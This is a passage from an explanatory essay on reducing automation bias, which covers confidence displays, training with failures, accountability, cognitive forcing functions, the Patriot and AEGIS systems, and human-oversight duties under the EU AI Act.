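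One group had seen no examples beforehand. Other groups had seen predictions the AI was confident about, ones it was unsure about, or one of each. A final group had seen one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Only this last disclosure reliably affected how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures of performance. The effect did not extend to people's trust in the system as a whole. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

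The set of images people saw explained about ten times as much of the variation in calibration as the disclosures did. The researchers infer that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but the same result could occur if nobody noticed. If everyone rated the AI at 70 per cent, people would look perfectly calibrated when it got 70 per cent of their images right, and 20 points off when it got half right. The ratings themselves varied much less between sets of images, which fits this second explanation. Participants also made no decisions with the AI, so the experiment measured their trust but not their reliance.

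Some people know a system's limits and ignore them. CSET quotes an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described testing Autopilot in 2016 and driving past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use", so a clearer manual would not have helped him.

Telling people a machine's actual error rate should reduce disuse as well as misuse, because it also corrects those who underrate the machine. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce reduced disuse by telling students how much better the aid was doing than they were. A list of failures without an error rate can only make people warier, including those who are already too wary.

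### Showing doubt case by case

Someone who knows a machine's overall error rate may still not know which of its answers to doubt. Suppose one invoice in ten is handwritten, and the bookkeeper's program misreads 41 per cent of those and 1 per cent of printed ones. If she knows only the overall error rate, 5 per cent, she does best to check everything, at an average cost of £2.50 an invoice. If the program marks the handwritten invoices as doubtful, she can check only those. She then does a tenth of the checking, and the average cost falls to about £1.51.

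McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. The pilots who saw the display stalled significantly less often because of ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

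This remedy can help even people who have no false beliefs about the machine. A pilot could know a system's overall reliability exactly and still not know which warnings to doubt. A display that marks the doubtful cases should also reduce disuse, because it shows which cases are sound. But the remedy works only as well as the machine's confidence estimates. For example, the quiz AI that answered carbon instead of nitrogen gave that answer with 93 per cent confidence.

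Another approach is to interrupt people only when they seem to be relying on the machine wrongly. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, 70 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, either by hand or by leaving the inspection to the drone. The system watched their behavior for signs that they trusted the drone too much or too little, then showed them a cue to reconsider. Such a system needs a standard for when relying on the drone is a mistake. The designers of a simulator can supply one, but on a real road it may be as hard to obtain as the correct answer about whether there is a pothole.

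### Training with failures

Some kinds of training have reduced automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which is right if "prevent" means "eliminate".

In her experiment with students working alone or in pairs, Skitka also varied the instructions. She told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and a second group that they must check them. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and the tendency to over-rely on aids. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong directives, respectively, and only the third did significantly better than the others. Adding "Verify" to each directive on the screen made no detectable difference.

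None of the instructions reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no alert. Unlike a wrong directive, a missing alert gives people no occasion to remember what they were taught.

The successful lesson taught students something about themselves. It probably did not work by correcting their view of the machine, because all of the students had already heard that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not. Skitka counted only errors made when the aid was wrong or silent, which leaves open whether the lesson also made students ignore correct directives.

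Seeing an automated aid fail can reduce misuse more than a warning does. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An aid raised the alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and suggested what to do. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

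During the test, the aid missed two more faults. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the first one in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures. For the second, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned students had apparently learned from the first fault what the others had learned in training, but on a real spacecraft, missing that fault could have killed someone.

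The benefit did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. When it gave a wrong one at the end, 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse in an earlier experiment, where false diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly but not to watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell's trainees learned to expect missed faults and then accepted wrong diagnoses. Trainers therefore need to include each kind of failure that matters.

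Practice with wrong diagnoses did reduce commission errors in a larger experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Eighty-eight engineering students used a similar simulation, and for half of them the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. At the end of the session, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Of those who had seen the earlier failure, 4.5 per cent followed it, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. These percentages represent about two people and nine people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

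The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust, which recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. These students opened 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to check those diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent in the other group, without taking detectably longer. These results are consistent with failures correcting an inflated opinion of the machine. But a failure may also make people more careful without changing their opinion, as it seems to have done for Russell and colleagues' drivers.

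It is better for operators to experience automation failures in training than on the job. Participants in a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh noticed many more failures when the computer's reliability alternated than when it stayed constant, but nobody would make a working machine less reliable to keep its operators alert.

### Answering for the result

If people rely on a machine because they have little at stake, one remedy is to hold them accountable for the results. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, 181 people used an automated aid. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

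Mosier and colleagues tried the same idea with airline pilots in their 1998 experiment. They told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Since every pilot shut down the healthy engine, these pilots presumably did better by noticing more of the failures that came without an alert. The difference may also reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable. Professional pilots already answer to employers and regulators for their flights, so a researcher's request may add little.

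Accountability can help when people know the risk but don't care enough about it. It is less useful for people who sincerely believe the machine is never wrong, because they see no reason to check it, even if a mistake would be ruinous.

Too much accountability can make people check when they shouldn't. If the bookkeeper had to pay the full cost of each misread invoice herself, she would check exactly when the firm would want her to. If a missed error cost her ten times as much, the equivalent of £1,000, she would check whenever the error rate was above about 0.2 per cent. She would then check every invoice from a program that misreads 1 per cent, although the firm would be better off if she didn't. Blame can have the same effect if managers punish people for following bad advice but never for ignoring good advice.

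### The effort of checking

Explanations can make a machine's mistakes more convincing, even though they should help people catch them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

Across five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task, as summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots. Suppose a tenant asks an AI whether a 90-page lease allows a dog. If the AI cites clause 41, the tenant can check the answer in a minute. If it writes a page of general reasoning about leases, the tenant still has to read all 90 pages. In the cost rule, a useful explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking.

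Making answers easier to check helps people who know that the machine makes mistakes but find checking tedious. It does less for those who think checking is pointless, though even they may check if it is easy enough. Easier checking need not cause disuse, because a person who checks a correct answer will usually accept it.

Designers can also add *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, for instance by hiding the AI's advice until people have given their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes, however, that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Users will probably switch such features off if they can.

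More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who most need the help. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when given no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better.

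Forcing people to think does not depend on what they believe about the machine, since even someone who overrates it has to think. The danger is disuse, because people who commit to an answer may defend it against better advice. Schoeffer and colleagues raised this as a problem for experiments, and it is equally a problem for a hospital that makes doctors write down a diagnosis before seeing the computer's.

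Requiring people to look at the evidence may not be enough to stop them from accepting an aid's mistakes. In the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 42 people diagnosed faults with an aid, and 18 of them accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. People who caught it had spent longer than usual on the readings, while those who missed it had not.

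In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as people had decided and asked what they had seen. Five people had followed the wrong diagnosis after opening all the necessary readings, and four of them could not recall the readings correctly. All five would have looked diligent in a log of which readings each person opened.

### Limiting what the machine does

A machine that shuts off where it works badly protects people whatever they believe about it. A lane-centring system could switch itself off on roads with intersections, so that even drivers who have not read the manual could not use it there. The system must be able to detect those conditions, and its limits must be set correctly. If they are too tight, nobody can use it in some places where it works well, and the designer has in effect imposed disuse.

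Attention monitoring also works without changing what people believe about the machine, but only against inattention. CSET reports that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. Locking out drivers who repeatedly ignore alerts, as Tesla did after the 2023 recall, is harder to disregard than an alert alone. But a lockout would not have helped the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment who were looking at the object they hit.

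Designers can also leave more of the job to people. In the experiment with 42 people, one version of the aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repair. People with this version took fewer of the steps needed to verify the most complex diagnoses. When they later worked without the aid, they controlled the system slightly worse than they had at the start, while the others had improved. However, they were no more likely than the others to accept the wrong diagnosis. The evidence that automating less maintains skills is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents commission errors.

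Requiring a person's approval is a milder limit, but it can become less effective with repeated use, as it did with the Claude Code users who approved dangerous commands. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) suggests reserving approval for rare actions with serious consequences, such as changing a prescription, and providing an undo button for routine actions that matter, such as recording a dose.

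One study compared three versions of a system that recognises pills and logs doses. The first asked for confirmation before recording a dose, the second recorded it and offered an undo button, and the third recorded it without either. Recognition worked the same way in all three. The 53 participants found the third version less disruptive but trusted it less. An undo button helps only people who notice the mistake, and the study did not measure how well participants caught errors. It is therefore evidence of what people will accept, not of what prevents misuse.

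### Patriot and AEGIS

CSET compares how the US Army runs its Patriot system with the very different way the Navy runs a similar system, AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at a threat without a human command, although an operator can stop them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The system had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator had confirmed the target.

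The operators probably overrated Patriot, since their training encouraged them to trust it without question. But even an operator with doubts would have had little time to act on them and little practice in doing so.

The Navy has people do more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact and can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be malfunctioning.

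This approach also led to a disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, which had AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. In effect this was disuse, though the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than deciding to distrust it.

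The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of incidents and the two services face different threats. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. Doubting the machine does not necessarily make people slower to fire, since under the manual sailors must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the correct response.

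The Army and the Navy could each change what operators did without changing the machine or correcting anyone's beliefs about it, because they chose the default mode, the number of people involved and what to practise. Such choices can reduce misuse even when haste or habit causes it, but pushing operators to rely too much on their own judgement risks more disuse.

### Who has to act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The design must also ensure that they can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

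These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Students whom Skitka taught about the bias still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives, and they missed about as many events that the automation didn't announce as the other students did. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person, but her pairs worked together and could rely on each other, which is harder when each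 person checks alone.

Many critics of warnings and awareness training think these measures shift the blame from designers to users. David Zipper of MIT, whom CSET quotes, makes this argument about American roads, where officials often attribute 94 per cent of crashes solely to human error. He says this "implies that nobody else could have prevented them". NHTSA reasoned similarly when it called drivers' misuse of Autopilot "foreseeable".

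CSET holds users partly responsible. It notes that people often blame the software when automated cars crash, and that inappropriate use deserves attention too. It recommends consistent design and standards for what users must understand. One practical reason to leave some responsibility with users is that designers often can't know what is at stake for them. The maker of a translation program can't tell whether a customer is translating a menu or a surgical consent form. If makers had to prevent every misuse of the program on consent forms, they might make it too cumbersome for menus.

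Organisations that use machines are also responsible for preventing misuse. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted over shortfalls it showed. Telling the branch operators to be careful with the software would not have saved them, because their prosecutors were the ones who trusted it too much.

The case for holding designers responsible is strongest when safety depends on users responding in a particular way. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could move the aircraft's controls to prevent a stall. When Boeing assessed the hazard, it assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction in certain ways. The software malfunctioned on three flights, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. On all three, the pilots responded differently than Boeing had assumed. Unlike an individual pilot, a manufacturer can test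 how a range of ordinary pilots respond in a simulator before it sells the aircraft.
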